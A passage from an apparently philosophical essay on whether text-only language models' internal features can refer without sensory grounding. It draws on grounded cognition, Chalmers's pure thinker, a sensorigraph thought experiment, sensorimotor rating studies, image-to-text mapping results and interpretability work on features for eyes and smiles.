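The features were often narrower than the scales they matched. One representative "social" feature, with a correlation of 0.38, was automatically labeled "Family and kinship relations". A feature like this might respond to "mother" but not to the caretaker's power over the minister. Because the ratings are judgments about words, a feature that matches them could track either social relations or how strongly people associate a word with social life.

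## Whether the lack of senses leaves a gap in the features

Most people have felt fear before they read about it, whereas a text-only model has only descriptions of it. A feature with no connection to perception or movement might be unable to refer to anything outside text, or it might refer but have poorer content because it leaves out how things look, smell or feel. Poorer content doesn't rule out reference. A person with no sense of smell can say something false about vanilla, so her word refers to vanilla, even though she doesn't know how it smells.

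### Grounded cognition

The best case for the first claim comes from *grounded cognition*, the view that concepts are made at least partly of sensory and motor representations. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed an influential version in 1999. On this view, thinking about a flower partly reactivates earlier experiences of seeing, touching and smelling flowers. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes a related hypothesis, embodied simulation, in which people understand a description by activating the perceptions, movements and emotions that go with it. This fits evidence that damage to the motor cortex, which controls movement, also makes it harder for people to process words for actions.

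If grounded cognition is right, a person's concept of a coconut contains traces left by actual coconuts, and she can compare those traces with the next one she meets. A text-only model has no similar traces to compare. A supporter of the theory could conclude that the model's "coconut" feature lacks the part that connects the concept to the fruit.

Evidence about human brains shows how people's concepts work, but other systems might have concepts of another kind. Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if humanlike understanding depends on having a body, models trained only on text can't understand language the way people do. They might still refer in some other way. Even Barsalou allows that AI systems could have concepts that aren't tied to any sense.

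### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against a strong version of the first claim, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A single possible exception would refute that version. He imagines an AI system with no senses or mental imagery that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a *pure thinker* seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that we should accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to.

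The lack of senses would leave a gap in every feature if all concepts were partly sensory. Chalmers accepts that "red" is partly sensory but finds this much less plausible for "two", and he reads the current evidence as showing that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations. There would also be a gap in every feature if all thought depended on relations to the environment. Putnam's arguments make this dependence plausible for "water", but they don't show that someone needs such relations to think that two plus two is four.

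Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because nobody perceives numbers. Chalmers grants that a pure thinker probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water, since it has no connection to either. He therefore adds language, arguing that a system that receives sentences about Obama could come to think about him much as newspaper readers do. This part of the argument depends on inherited reference, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks only people can inherit reference.

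Chalmers also accepts that such a system would have gaps. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing", or perhaps space. He compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. Mary can use the word "red" and answer questions about it, but she doesn't know what red looks like. Her case supports the second claim and counts against the first.

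Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite several studies in which people blind from birth represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. If a woman blind from birth says that ripe bananas are blue, she has said something false about their colour, so her word "blue" presumably refers to a colour. But blind people have other senses, and Xu and colleagues note that touch and sensations inside the body correlate with visual knowledge. These cases show that a person can refer to colours without seeing them, but not that a system with no senses could refer to anything.

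### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether having every kind of sensory data would be enough for a model to refer to things. They imagine that millions of people receive a brain implant at birth, the *sensorigraph*, which perfectly records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Developers then train a neural network on the recordings, perhaps in five-second pieces, to predict each piece from the ones before it.

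This network, the *S-model*, could convincingly continue any recording, including the person's speech. Its representation of the word "dog" would be richly connected to the sight of dogs, the sound of barking and the movements of throwing a ball, so the network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as a system could have. Yet it would learn as a language model does, by predicting the next item in a record of other people's dealings with the world, without ever interacting with a dog itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't by itself provide reference.

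The thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who thinks that adding cameras and microphones would solve the grounding problem. It doesn't show that a system could refer without any sensory connection, because such a connection could be necessary without being sufficient. It also leaves out control, since the S-model has recordings of movements but never moves anything or finds out whether a movement worked. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks why they considered a body and extra senses separately instead of together, with feedback between them. A defender of grounded cognition could say that the S-model lacks the feedback it needs.

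Coelho Mollo and Millière also grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does. They place language models, models trained on captioned images and the S-model on a continuum by how much of that information each can obtain. This ranking concerns how rich a model's content could be, which researchers can partly measure.

### Ratings of smell, sight and movement

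Xu and colleagues compared four models with people on 18 scales, using about 4,400 English words for most of them. Seven scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how large a thing it names, don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience something through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

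The models at first produced objections that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead of how much "you" do. Most correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings were above 0.5 on the seven general scales, but the correlations were significantly weaker on the other scales.

The researchers also compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did.

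| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On every sensory and motor scale, both text-only models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers describe movements less often than sights, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

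They also argue that training on images helps. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people's ratings link closely to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of this link accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM.

However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and that training alone can't easily explain its results on taste. People's taste ratings barely correlate with their vision ratings (0.01). Yet for taste, the gap between how well the model agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. Some of the gap in the text-only models of 2023 therefore probably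 came from weaknesses in those models rather than from the limits of text.

### Learning to rate without new senses

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, give further reason for caution about such ratings. They found that although GPT-4o mini accepts images, before any further training its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings.

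Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on human ratings, without adding any pictures or sounds. To compare the results, they treated the ratings for each word *w* as a list of numbers, *r*(*w*), and measured how far apart two words are:

distance between *a* and *b* = ‖*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)‖

They calculated these distances from the model's ratings and from people's, and correlated the two sets. On English words, the correlation was 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after fine-tuning on English ratings. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but fine-tuning on them also raised the correlation for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

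The transfer to another language and to movement suggests that the model did more than memorise numbers. It probably had much of the relevant information from earlier training and learned to use it in ratings. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved much less, so part of what it learned was specific to the task. Taste remained the weakest scale, with a correlation of 0.56 even after fine-tuning on English ratings. The researchers attribute this to people giving most words a taste score near zero.

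Both studies rely on the ratings that models wrote, which aren't direct evidence about features. A feature could carry information about smell that the model doesn't use when it rates words.

### From pictures to a language model

Other researchers have compared internal activity directly. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2023) connected networks trained on images to a text-only language model without changing either. They trained only a linear map between the two:

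*s* = *W v* + *b*

Here *v* is the image network's vector for a picture, and *s* is what the language model receives in place of word vectors. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. The language model could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. One of the image networks was trained without any language. Its vectors conveyed properties such as an animal's size about as well as the other networks' vectors did, but were worse at conveying which animal the picture showed.

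Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a similar comparison by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who found a broad structural correspondence between 12 text-only language models and 14 models trained on images. Their finding extends the result for colour words to a much wider vocabulary.

A linear map can rotate and stretch an arrangement of points, but it can't create a complicated arrangement from an unrelated one. The map's success is therefore good evidence that text gives a model some of the structure that pictures have. It doesn't show that the language model's features were already about what the pictures show, because the model had no link of its own between words and pictures. That link came from the captioned pictures used to train the map.

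*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general claim, that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality even when they train on different kinds of data. One measure of convergence uses captioned pictures. For each item, researchers find the *k* most similar captions according to a language model and the *k* most similar pictures according to an image model, and calculate the share that the two lists have in common:

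*m* = (number of items on both lists) / *k*

Better language models tended to score higher against image models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 items and lists of ten neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average, so the similarity is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or something important, and note that pictures and text may contain different information.

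If text supplies most of the structure needed to answer questions in words, adding images should make little difference to the answers. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without images on standardised exams, and their scores were usually equal or very similar. He suggests that the small advantages of the version with images may come from facts that were in its training images but not in its training text.

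### Eyes in prose, in characters and in code

Some pictures are written as text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a drawing, and the SVG format describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on the eyes of a face in both formats. The feature is also active on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed from the drawings every comment that might identify the face or its parts.

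The feature depends strongly on what comes before the eyes. An "@" activates it below the first two lines of an ASCII head, but not by itself. In SVG, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes before the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. The number of characters in each line of the ASCII drawing and the colours of the SVG circles also affected the activation.

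These results rule out a feature for a particular character or piece of code, but it is less clear whether the feature tracks the picture or the order of the code. SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a filled face would hide any eyes written before it. In a human-made drawing of a dog, features for the nose became active only after the researchers moved the nose's circle below the eyes in the code. This presumably left the picture looking the same, so the order matters by itself. One explanation is that the model processes the code from start to finish and can't identify what a circle represents until it has processed enough of the drawing.

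The researchers also tested steering in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not been trained to be an assistant. They found features using ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, then gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Setting the "smile" feature to a negative value made the model draw a frown, and about half that value produced a straight mouth. Strengthening the "cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features found through ordinary sentences could thus change the shapes in a drawing to match their meaning.

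But photographs may have contributed to both models' features for eyes and smiles, even though every drawing in the tests was text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, and when Anthropic launched Haiku 3.5 with text input only, it announced that image input would follow. Repeating the tests on a text-only model such as Llama 3.1 8B would show whether images were necessary. Finding similar features there would be evidence that text can teach a model where eyes belong in a face, perhaps through drawings whose code names their parts.

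Such a result would also make it harder to say what counts as a sense. Chalmers points out that a language model can process an image file and a textual version of it in very similar ways. He tentatively suggests that if models can have sensory representations at all, a text-only model could have them when it processes the textual version. However, few descriptions in ordinary writing are as complete as an SVG file, which specifies an image in text, and smells have no comparable written form.

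### What the measurements can decide

These measurements all concern how much of people's knowledge a model has, so they bear on the second claim but can't settle whether features need senses to refer. A model can rate the taste of vanilla inaccurately and still have a feature about vanilla, just as a person who can't smell can still talk about vanilla. Perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't establish reference either, because Bender and Koller could attribute them to patterns in what people write about taste.

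The evidence on the second claim supports a gap that varies by subject and that better models and more training can reduce. The gap should matter least for concepts such as honesty and power, which have no characteristic look or smell. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for how pleasant a word is and 0.62 for how much control a word makes people feel. The gap is more likely to affect fear, which people know partly through a racing heart and a tight stomach. On the scale for sensations inside the body, the ratings from both text-only models in Xu and colleagues' study matched individual people's ratings far less closely than those people's ratings matched each other.
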